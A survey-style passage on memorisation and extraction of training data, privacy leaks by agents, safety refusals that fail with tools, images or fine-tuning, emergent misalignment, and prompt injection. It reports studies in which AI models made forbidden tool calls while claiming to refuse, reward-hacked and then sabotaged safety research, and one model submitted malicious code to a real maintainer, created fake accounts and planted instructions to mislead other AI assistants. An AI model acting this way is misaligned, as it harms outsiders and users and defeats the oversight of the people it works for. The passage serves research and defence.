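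Removing repeated text from the training data can reduce memorisation. In a matched comparison of models with 1.5 billion parameters, it cut memorisation from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent among passages that had originally occurred fewer than 35 times. It did not help with passages that had occurred hundreds of times, probably because the software missed copies with small differences.

Model size affects memorisation less than the formula suggests when the training data change. The OPT models, trained on a different but overlapping dataset with duplicates removed, memorised far less of GPT-Neo's training data than the GPT-Neo models did. Even the 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorised a smaller share than the smallest GPT-Neo model. The researchers could not tell whether this was because OPT's developers had removed duplicates or because some of the passages were missing from its data.

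### Image generators memorise too

Models that are not trained to predict text one token at a time can also memorise, but the 2022 study has some evidence that the training objective affects how much. T5, which fills in blanks, memorised 3.5 per cent of passages that occurred 100 times, compared with 53.6 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of about the same size, which predicts one token at a time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because T5 learned from different data and was tested on restoring scattered missing tokens instead of continuing a passage.

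Image generators are less closely related to language models, but they can also reproduce their training data. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures, and creates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion, a popular open model, with the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in its training data. Among 175 million generated images, they found 94 near-identical copies of training pictures. Most of the images they recovered were photographs of recognisable people.

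That is a very small share, and it comes from the pictures most likely to be memorised. Google's Imagen reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures it was tested on. It also reproduced 3 of 500 unusual pictures that occurred only once in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. Imagen was larger than Stable Diffusion and trained for longer on fewer pictures, and any of these differences could explain the result.

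Nasr and colleagues also compared small diffusion models with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. The part of a GAN that generates images never receives the training images. It learns only through a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. In a million attempts each, two diffusion models reproduced 301 and 232 images from a standard training set, while five GANs each reproduced between 49 and 150. The design affected how much the models memorised, but none of the designs tested prevented memorisation.

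Diffusion models and GANs memorised many of the same pictures. In a separate test, diffusion models reproduced 1,280 training pictures and a GAN reproduced 361. Both reproduced 244 of the same pictures, compared with about 10 expected by chance. Something about those pictures evidently makes them easy to memorise, whatever the network. When the researchers removed near-duplicates from the data and retrained a diffusion model, it reproduced 986 pictures instead of 1,280, so duplication explains only part of the memorisation.

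Later image generators had the same flaw. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) recovered training images from several, including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4, and found largely intact copies even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that such demonstrations usually rely on extra information, such as the original captions. These demonstrations are better evidence of what the networks store than of how often an ordinary user would receive a copy.

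### Whole books in the weights

By 2025 researchers were recovering entire novels from language models. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Most models had memorised very little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from the collection, but it had memorised almost all of Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel.

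| Model | *Harry Potter*, recited at least 1 time in 100 | *Harry Potter*, recited at least 1 time in 2 | *Sandman Slim*, recited at least 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The percentages are shares of each book's text. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta. All three models had Books3 in their training data, so being in the data was not enough for a book to be memorised. The two Llama models have nearly the same number of parameters, so size can't explain why the later one memorised so much more of *Harry Potter*. Extra copies and quotations elsewhere in its training data are a likely reason, but the experiment did not test this.

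Cooper and colleagues then generated a near-exact copy of the whole Harry Potter novel from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which lacks the post-training that teaches a chatbot to refuse such requests.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried the same with four commercial chatbots in August and September 2025. They counted only nearly word-for-word passages of at least 100 words, in the right order.

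| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter novel recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models, so Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it may still have memorised the rest. Harry Potter was also an extreme case. The team tried 13 books published before 2021, and most attempts recovered 10 per cent or less. However, they extracted nearly all of *1984* and of two out-of-copyright books from Claude. The team recovered none of a novel published in July 2025, after the developers had trained all four models.

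### Post-training hides text that it does not erase

A chatbot that declines to recite a novel may have lost the text in post-training, or may still have it memorised. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) gives an early hint that memorised text can survive post-training. It reports recovering more than 10,000 memorised passages from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, even though OpenAI had trained the model to behave as a chatbot. The passages included personal details of dozens of people.

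Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested the two explanations more directly with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released both as a base model and in an instruction-tuned version. They measured how much of a book's text the model reproduced in matching runs of five words or more. The figure was as high as 92 per cent for the base model and between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent for the instruction-tuned version. They then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version on novels by Haruki Murakami, and its recall of books by other writers rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent.

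The text of those books can't have come from Murakami's novels, so it must have survived instruction tuning. Some of it may still have been lost, since recall did not return to the base model's level. As Bommasani and colleagues predicted, the tuned model inherited a flaw from its base model, but it mostly did not show that flaw until after further training.

The same thing happened with commercial models. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words of any of the 81 test books. Afterwards, verbatim passages of more than 50 words covered 69 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had about the same effect as fine-tuning on Murakami, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues think that fine-tuning on text the model memorised in pretraining reactivates its memory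 of other such text.

Their headline percentages need some care because, in the tests on other authors' books, about three-quarters of the matching words were in runs of only five to nine words, and many of these could be common phrases. The percentages also can't be compared with those of Ahmed and colleagues, who ignored runs under 100 words. The long runs, some of which exceeded 460 words, are much stronger evidence.

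GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 come from three different companies, but after fine-tuning they recalled mostly the same books to a similar extent, with correlations of at least 0.90. As with the image generators, the most likely explanation is their training data. The models also recalled better-known books more fully, and 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or LibGen, another pirated collection. This evidence is circumstantial because the companies have not published the full contents of their training data.

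Developers can also filter out recited text outside the model. Google's service sometimes returned an empty response and a notice that named the book, which lowered some of Gemini's scores. Such a filter protects users of that service but does not change the model's weights. The weights matter in copyright law because courts disagree about whether a model itself contains copies. A German court ruled that it can, but the case was under appeal in January 2026. The English High Court found in November 2025 that Stable Diffusion does not store its training data.

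How often current models reproduce novels is a poor guide to how often they reveal personal details, because a bestseller appears in the training data many times, whole or in quotations, while a private phone number may appear once. The small models of 2022 rarely memorised text that occurred only once, but GPT-2 did reproduce a few rare items, and larger models need fewer repetitions to memorise text. Liu and colleagues cite two studies that found a similar reactivation after fine-tuning on text containing personal data, so a model that refuses to give out an address may still have memorised it.

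### Passing on what an agent has just read

An assistant with access to someone's files can disclose a secret that was never in any training set. Often it has permission to read the information, and the mistake is sending it to the wrong person. Most researchers decide what counts as a mistake using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it suits the setting in which people shared the information. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) lists what has to be specified: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions for sharing it. For example, a customer's postal address is appropriate in a message arranging a delivery but not in a request for product support.

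An agent can also leak data to software. When it uses another company's tool, that company receives whatever the agent writes into the tool call, and the user may see nothing wrong in the final answer.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 936 office tasks set in working copies of applications such as email, calendars and documents. In one task, a recruiter asks the agent to send an update on a job candidate, using emails and shared documents. An agent running GPT-6 Astra found the candidate's background check in this material and passed details from it to the hiring manager, who did not need them.

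Suppose this candidate's phone number is on 200 web pages in the training data, while the background check exists only in the employer's files. If the developer deletes the web pages and retrains the model, the model is no more likely to produce the right phone number than any other. But the agent can still leak the background check, because it reads the file during the task and can copy from the prompt without having memorized anything about the candidate.

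Guo and colleagues invented all the records in their benchmark, so the agents could not have memorised them. The 12 agents still leaked protected information in between 32.5 per cent of tasks (Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code) and 94.4 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software). The same model's rate could vary by more than 10 percentage points depending on the agent software.

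These results come from a stress test and don't estimate everyday leakage. The researchers wrote the instructions to make leaks more likely, for instance by asking for a message the recipient could understand without other documents, though they never asked for the protected details. Each task had an average of about three protected details, which gave the agent several chances to fail. A language model, rather than a panel of people, judged which disclosures were inappropriate. It had to reach the same verdict while playing three characters with strict, moderate and relaxed views on privacy, and then check the verdict against a written privacy policy.

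Running each task five times raised the leakage rates by only 4 to 19 percentage points. If the best agent had leaked at random, with a 32.5 per cent chance on every run of every task, about 86 per cent of tasks would have produced a leak within five runs, but at most 52 per cent did. The agents therefore tended to leak on the same tasks each time, which suggests consistent misjudgements more than occasional slips.

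How often the agents leaked information depended heavily on its type. On average, they leaked credit card details in 17.1 per cent of cases and US social security numbers in 29.4 per cent, but booking details in 76.5 per cent and personal preferences in 84.7 per cent. A card number looks sensitive wherever it appears, but the agents were much worse at judging when a hotel booking is sensitive, which depends on who is asking.

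Being better at a task does not stop an agent from leaking private data. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer as a person would, with several applications open. When asked to send a manager the list of office supplies, an agent may also include private notes or calendar entries it finds. Leakage differed by more than 80 percentage points among agents that completed tasks about equally well. The researchers also varied how the agents received the contents of the screen, and traced the leaks to the mixing of information from different applications, not to the use of images.

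*Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents in groups became more likely to disclose sensitive information after seeing other agents do so. None of these leaks required an attacker, although hostile instructions in an email or web page can also cause leaks.

Developers can train models to judge disclosures better. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate settings 39 per cent of the time in an early test. It also reports that a team led by Lan (2026) has since reduced such disclosures substantially through reinforcement learning on a small set of invented cases, without making the model worse at its tasks. Developers can also give the agent only the data its task requires. That would work for a background check stored in a separate folder. In Guo and colleagues' tasks, however, the protected details are in the same emails and documents as the information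 the agent needs, so blocking those files would also stop the agent from doing its job.

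## Do learned refusals carry over to tool calls, images and further fine-tuning?

Developers have dealt with another early criticism, toxic output, mainly by training models to refuse. The criticism drew on *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), in which Samuel Gehman's team had models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 continue sentence openings from web pages, 25 times each, and scored the results with an automatic toxicity detector. About half of the harmless openings led to at least one continuation that the detector rated as toxic. If every harmless opening carried the same risk, about 3 per cent of their continuations would have been toxic, a small risk for one user but a serious problem for a product with millions of users.

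Training the models further on harmless text reduced toxic output more than blocking a list of bad words did, but none of the methods the team tried eliminated it.

### How a model learns to decline

Base models have no particular tendency to refuse, so developers teach refusal in post-training. People write polite refusals for the model to imitate, or compare two replies to a harmful request and choose the one that declines. In constitutional AI, a variant Anthropic introduced, a model does much of the comparing, guided by written principles.

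This training changes what a model tends to write more than what it can write. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, produced about a quarter less toxic output than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request the difference disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. OpenAI had trained it mainly to follow instructions, whereas later chatbots were trained far more to refuse.

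Most refusal training consists of written requests and replies. From this, a model might learn to avoid helping with a harmful aim in any form, or it might only learn to open a chat reply with an apology when the request looks like those in its training. Both habits fit the training equally well and lead to the same refusals in ordinary chats.

Xiangyu Qi's team (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found signs that safety training had mainly changed how small open chat models begin their answers. They compared the probabilities that a chat model and its base model gave to each token of a harmful answer. The probabilities differed mostly over the first few tokens, and further into the answer the chat model behaved much like its base. A tool call begins differently from a chat reply, so it is a natural place to look for failures of this training.

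### Refusing in words while making the call

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) scored models' words and actions separately. They gave six models the role of an assistant in one of six fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law. Each assistant had four or five tools, such as one that queried patient records, and in most runs a user tried to get it to misuse them. Software compared every tool call with a list of forbidden ones. It also searched the model's final message for refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", and for private details the researchers had planted in the data. The message counted as safe if it contained a refusal phrase and none of those details.

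Of the study's 17,420 runs, 13,533 involved attempted misuse and the rest involved legitimate requests. In a third of the runs, the model's instructions told it to check that each action was authorised and to explain its refusal if a request seemed to violate privacy rules. In another third, the instructions encouraged it to call tools freely.

| Model | No forbidden call, ordinary instructions | No forbidden call, safety instructions | Refused in words but made the call, safety instructions |
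|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 7% |

Even with safety instructions, the models refused in words and made the forbidden call anyway in 219 of about 4,500 runs, or roughly one in twenty. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its message while its tool call contained the real social security number. A refusal was therefore an unreliable sign of what a model had done. Cartagena and Teixeira measure this with a conditional probability:

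$$P(\text{forbidden call}\mid\text{refusal in words})=\frac{\text{runs with both}}{\text{runs with a refusal in words}}$$

When the instructions encouraged tool use, the rate was 79 per cent (211 of 266) for GPT-5.2 and 7 per cent for Claude. With safety instructions, it ranged from 1 per cent for Claude to 31 per cent for DeepSeek.

With safety instructions, the models made a forbidden call in more than a third of runs on average, and only about one in seven of those runs also contained a refusal. Claude's lead was due in large part to how seldom it used tools. With ordinary instructions, it made no call at all in 74 per cent of the misuse runs. In runs with at least one call, each model avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 per cent of the time.

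The 219 cases are hard to interpret. The simulated tools returned all their data regardless of the query, and in four of the six fields any call to a data tool counted as forbidden. The software scored only the message that followed the last call. A model that looked up a record, identified the problem and declined to pass the record on would therefore count as refusing in words but taking the forbidden action. Cartagena and Teixeira think this unlikely for the 167 cases with a single forbidden call, but a model that looked once and then refused would also fall into this group. In a real company, its query would still have gone through, but the user would not have received the private details.

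Blocked calls may also have inflated the count. In a third of the runs, software intercepted forbidden calls and removed private details from the results. A model that then told the user it could not get the data might have matched the pattern for a refusal. The published rates imply that these runs produced about half of the study's cases. Blocking did protect the data. With ordinary instructions, it reduced by 6 to 31 percentage points the share of runs in which private details reached the user. As expected, it did not make models attempt fewer forbidden calls, since they encountered the block only after making one.

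Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate internal pathways, and that safety training has mostly affected word choice, but they did not examine the networks. The separation can't be complete, because a few sentences of safety instructions raised the share of runs without a forbidden call by 15 to 42 percentage points in their tests. They never gave the models the same requests without tools, so they can't show that a refusal failed to carry over.

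### The same request with and without tools

Several teams have compared a model's refusals in chat with its refusals when it acts as an agent. Cartagena and Teixeira cite a study by Kumar and colleagues in which a web-browsing agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people reworded the requests, although GPT-4o refused the same requests in chat.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two older open models with requests that were not attacks. Each model acted as a bank's assistant and was told not to transfer more than $1,000 at once or split a larger sum to get round the limit. It received the same requests and rules with and without a working transfer tool. The table gives the share of cases in which each model broke the rule. Without the tool, this meant recommending a violation, and with the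 tool, it meant attempting or making a forbidden transfer.

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B, no tool | Llama 3.1 70B, tool | Mistral 7B, no tool | Mistral 7B, tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Appeals to authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

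In one example, the chatbot correctly declined to move $2,000 because of the limit. But when the same model had the tool, it proposed two transfers of $1,000 and made both.

Yu and colleagues claim perfect compliance without tools in their abstract, but this is true only of Llama. For Mistral, the tool made no difference to plain or emergency requests. The two conditions also measure different things, since a chatbot that cannot move money can break the rule only by giving bad advice. Even so, the rise in Llama's violations is too large to dismiss. It is unclear why, on the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer 82 per cent of the time when software blocked such transfers, but completed one only 41 per cent of the time when nothing did. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to execution constraints, but they also write that the model received the same feedback in both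 settings, so the rates should have been closer.

The language of a request can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful tool call. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, paired harmful requests with the address of a relevant web page and recorded whether the model fetched it. On average, the ten models tested fetched the page for 46.9 per cent of requests in English and 67.4 per cent of the same requests in six other languages. The models did not simply use tools more often in those languages. Four commercial models fetched the page for about 95 per cent of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but for 39.1 per cent of harmful requests in English and 73.3 per cent in Igbo.

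Fetching a page does not itself give harmful help, because the model can still decline to use it. Nawal and colleagues found that, after fetching, the commercial models also gave harmful answers more often in the other languages, while the smallest models gave them less often. This does not show that the smallest models were safer in those languages, because only 40 per cent of their harmless answers checked in Chinese and Hindi were real refusals. In about half, the model failed to understand the request or to write a usable answer.

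### An attack that the model called harmful

The models in these tests were responding to what a user had asked for. In July 2026, a model took a harmful route to a legitimate goal during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, a standard computer security exercise. The model had access to the real internet, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations.

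In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also planted instructions meant to mislead other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions to find out what they can do. The run therefore doesn't show how often customers would see such behaviour.

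During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of the model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious code went out and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it directly about the attack.

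Once the researchers had added about four facts showing the harm, Mythos 5, when asked, said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When it continued the task instead of answering, the added facts made no difference, and it went on with the attack in every run even with all 16 in place. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs. The models in *Mind the GAP* also responded strongly to written instructions.

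Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently continued with an attack that they called harmful when asked: Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued. The size of the inconsistency between the models' answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models were clearly inconsistent: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

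Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they could not test this because they had no access to the training. A direct question also draws attention to the maintainer, whom a model may not consider during a task. When a model attacked, its written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of runs, depending on the model.

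The researchers also say Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". It often argued that the maintainer must be fictional because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. All 15 kinds of faulty argument they catalogued supported the conclusion that would let the attack go ahead. This is suggestive, but the maintainer was in fact real, so a model that reached the right conclusion had good arguments available and needed fewer bad ones. A stronger sign is that when the researchers repeated their question after each turn, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found no evidence for this.

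Järviniemi and colleagues tested how general the behaviour was by running eight models through 100 simulated security exercises that each offered a chance to attack an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
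| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it ran into difficulties. The low rates of the newer Claude models may reflect better training, but these models also identified the exercise as a test of their conduct much more often. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89 per cent of runs it stated in its reasoning that its tools' output was made up. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would appear in real use.

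### Images and tools

Many chatbots can now zoom in on a picture or run code on it before they answer. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested whether this affects refusals by multimodal large language models (MLLMs). They gave 11 models harmful requests from three existing benchmarks. The requests came with pictures, such as a photograph of a pickpocket with a question about how to do the same. Each model answered them once without tools and once with the option of zooming, labelling objects, reading text in the image or running code. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each answer was a refusal, and it agreed with people on 97 of 100 sampled answers.

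| Model | Failed to refuse, no tools | Failed to refuse, tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% |
| AdaReasoner | 66.3% | 71.2% |
| Average of all 11 | 32.3% | 38.0% |

All 11 models refused less often with tools on all three benchmarks. On average, refusals fell by 5.7 percentage points, from about 68 to 62 per cent, a loss of roughly one refusal in twelve. Most refusals carried over, although the paper's title suggests a more complete failure. The choice of model mattered far more than whether it had tools.

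The comparison is matched except for the instructions, which had to mention the tools. To check whether that difference mattered, Takehi and colleagues ran the five commercial models with both short and detailed instructions. Tools raised the failure rate by 3.8 points with the short version and 4.2 with the detailed one, while changing only the instructions shifted it by at most half a point. The failure rate of Google's Gemini 3 Flash rose much more, from 33.1 to 48.2 per cent, in its "Agentic Vision" mode, which has built-in image tools. The researchers could not control those tools, so other differences between the two modes may have contributed.

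The failure rate seems to depend more on whether the models use a tool at all than on what the tool returns. To test whether zooming caused failures by cropping out the harmful part of the picture, the researchers gave the models a fake zoom tool that always returned the original image. The failure rate was 34.0 per cent with the real tool and 34.2 per cent with the fake one.

The first of two proposed explanations is context dilution, in which the harmful request becomes less prominent as tool output accumulates after it. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures were close to zero when it made no tool call and became more common with each additional call. The causation could also run the other way, because a model that refuses early makes no further calls to examine the image.

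A second, more informative experiment repeated the user's request and picture just before the model wrote its final answer. The failure rate fell for every model, by 7.6 per cent on average. If that is a relative reduction, it amounts to about 3 points, or half of the increase caused by the tools. Repeating the request helped, but this does not prove that dilution was the cause, because a reminder might also have made models without tools more cautious.

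The second explanation is that describing what the tools found displaces attention to safety. Takehi and colleagues took requests that a model refused both with and without tools, and compared how the refusals began. The share that opened with a refusal or a safety concern fell from 81 per cent without tools to 48 per cent with them, and most replies with tools opened by describing the picture. The change did no harm in these cases, since every reply still ended in a refusal. But Qi's team found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, so a model that starts with a description instead of a refusal may be more likely to go on and help.

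### Harmless fine-tuning data

Customers who fine-tune a chatbot can weaken its refusals without meaning to, because fine-tuning changes the weights that produce them. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 chatbot on 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning them on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of requests that received a fully harmful answer rose from about 5 to 32 per cent for GPT-3.5 and from under 1 to about 16 per cent for Llama 2.

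Nothing in the new data encouraged harm. The models probably lost some of their habit of refusing because almost every example showed the assistant doing as asked. Learning to handle images can have the same effect. When the team fine-tuned the Llama 2 chatbot on questions about pictures, which is how developers built early multimodal models such as LLaVA, its rate of harmful answers rose from zero to about 19 per cent.

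Some harmless fine-tuning examples weaken a model's refusals much more than others. In *What Is in Your "Safe" Data?*, Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson (2024) found that fine-tuning a Llama 2 chatbot on 100 selected examples from ordinary datasets led it to comply with more than 70 per cent of harmful requests, compared with under 20 per cent after fine-tuning on 100 random ones. A provider that screens customers' data for harmful content would have no reason to reject either set.

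The depth of the training appears to be part of the cause. When Qi's team changed the fine-tuning objective in their 2024 paper to penalise large changes to the first few tokens of an answer, the models kept most of their refusals and still learned the new task. Mixing examples of refusals into the customer's data also helps, though in the 2023 experiments it did not fully restore the original behaviour. These studies used small or old models, so their percentages may not apply to late-2026 systems. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with memorised novels, which post-training had hidden and fine-tuning brought back. By contrast, fine-tuning on suitable data can sometimes remove social bias.

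### Broad misconduct from a narrow task

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in areas the data doesn't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley's team (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. They asked the fine-tuned model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20 per cent of its answers were malicious or deceptive, or favoured AI domination over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

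Two control experiments narrow down the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code showed no such change. Neither did a model fine-tuned on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, which seems to have depended on the examples showing an assistant harming an unsuspecting user.

This is a different failure from losing refusals. Betley's team also tested a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model still refused most such requests and accepted far fewer than this version did, but it gave more malicious answers to the open questions. A test that counted only refusals would have made the insecure-code model look fairly safe.

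Later studies found the effect with other kinds of data and in much smaller models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it with bad medical, financial or sports advice, in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang's team at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the network. They found a pattern of activity that was strongest on pretraining text about morally questionable characters, and strengthening or weakening it made a model's misconduct more or less frequent. On this account, the model had already learned what such characters are like from pretraining on human writing, and the narrow task made it more likely to write like one. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely undid the damage.

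Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without anyone choosing bad examples. Monte MacDiarmid's team at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat, and also began to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research. After ordinary safety training based on chats, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

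This experiment followed one model through a known course of training, whereas the comparisons looked at finished products, so it is the most direct evidence that safety learned in conversation may not extend to actions. Three remedies worked: making the safety training more varied, preventing the cheating, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there. The last of these stopped the cheating from generalising to other misconduct.

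## What new risk arises when a model reads outside content and can act?

If a web page, e-mail or shared document contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, an agent may follow it, even though neither the user nor the developer wrote it. When someone plants such a sentence on purpose, security researchers call this prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. The forbidden tool calls in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests instead began with a user's request, and Claude Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project without anyone suggesting it.

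### A summary and an order for sandwiches

Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to summarise a caterer's e-mail, which ends with the line "Please reply to confirm 40 sandwiches for Friday". The model receives the worker's request and the e-mail as a single sequence of tokens. It should report that the caterer wants a confirmation, but it might write the confirmation instead. If the assistant can only produce text, the worker only gets an odd summary, but if it can send e-mail, the caterer gets an order that nobody at the office decided to place.

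The model makes the same mistake in both cases, but it hardly mattered in 2020, because the person who typed the prompt usually also chose the text and read the answer, and people have little reason to trick their own assistant. Search and e-mail bring in text from strangers, and tools let the model act on a misreading. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the company's browser agent, lists forwarding a sensitive e-mail, sending money and deleting files among the possible results. Agents also leak private data without an attacker, as in Guo and colleagues' office tasks, but prompt injection may let a stranger choose what leaks and who receives it.

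### Does the cause lie in the model?

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre by David C, one of its technical directors, compares prompt injection with an older problem in databases. Websites query their databases in a language called SQL. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into an SQL command, the database may run part of that text. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

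A language model has no separate channels for instructions and outside content. It only predicts the next token from everything before it, so it may follow instructions contained in the content it reads. David C concludes that developers may never fully remove this flaw.

Developers mark where each source's text begins, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text, and they work only as well as the model has learned to use them. Diffusion language models share this flaw, as do multimodal models, which take in pictures and words as one sequence. It therefore doesn't depend on next-token prediction, and nearly every current model in the class has it. Post-training probably makes it worse, because a base model follows instructions unreliably wherever they appear, and instruction tuning makes it much more inclined to follow them.

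A model can learn to tell instructions from data, just as it learns grammar, even though its architecture does not enforce the distinction. But a learned distinction lacks a database's guarantee that the two will stay separate.

OpenAI also expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection, but for a different reason. It compares the attacks to scams and social engineering, which work on people. If that comparison is right, a separate channel for data would not be enough, because an assistant, unlike a database, sometimes has to follow instructions in what it reads. For example, a user may tell it to "do whatever the landlord's e-mail asks". Somebody or something has to judge which instructions the user would want followed, and people get this wrong too.

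### How often the attacks succeed

Gray Swan, a security firm, built the most widely used public test with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. The firm held competitions in which people attacked leading models, then kept the attacks that worked on many of those models. An attack succeeds if the agent takes a harmful and irreversible action, such as destroying data or making a payment.

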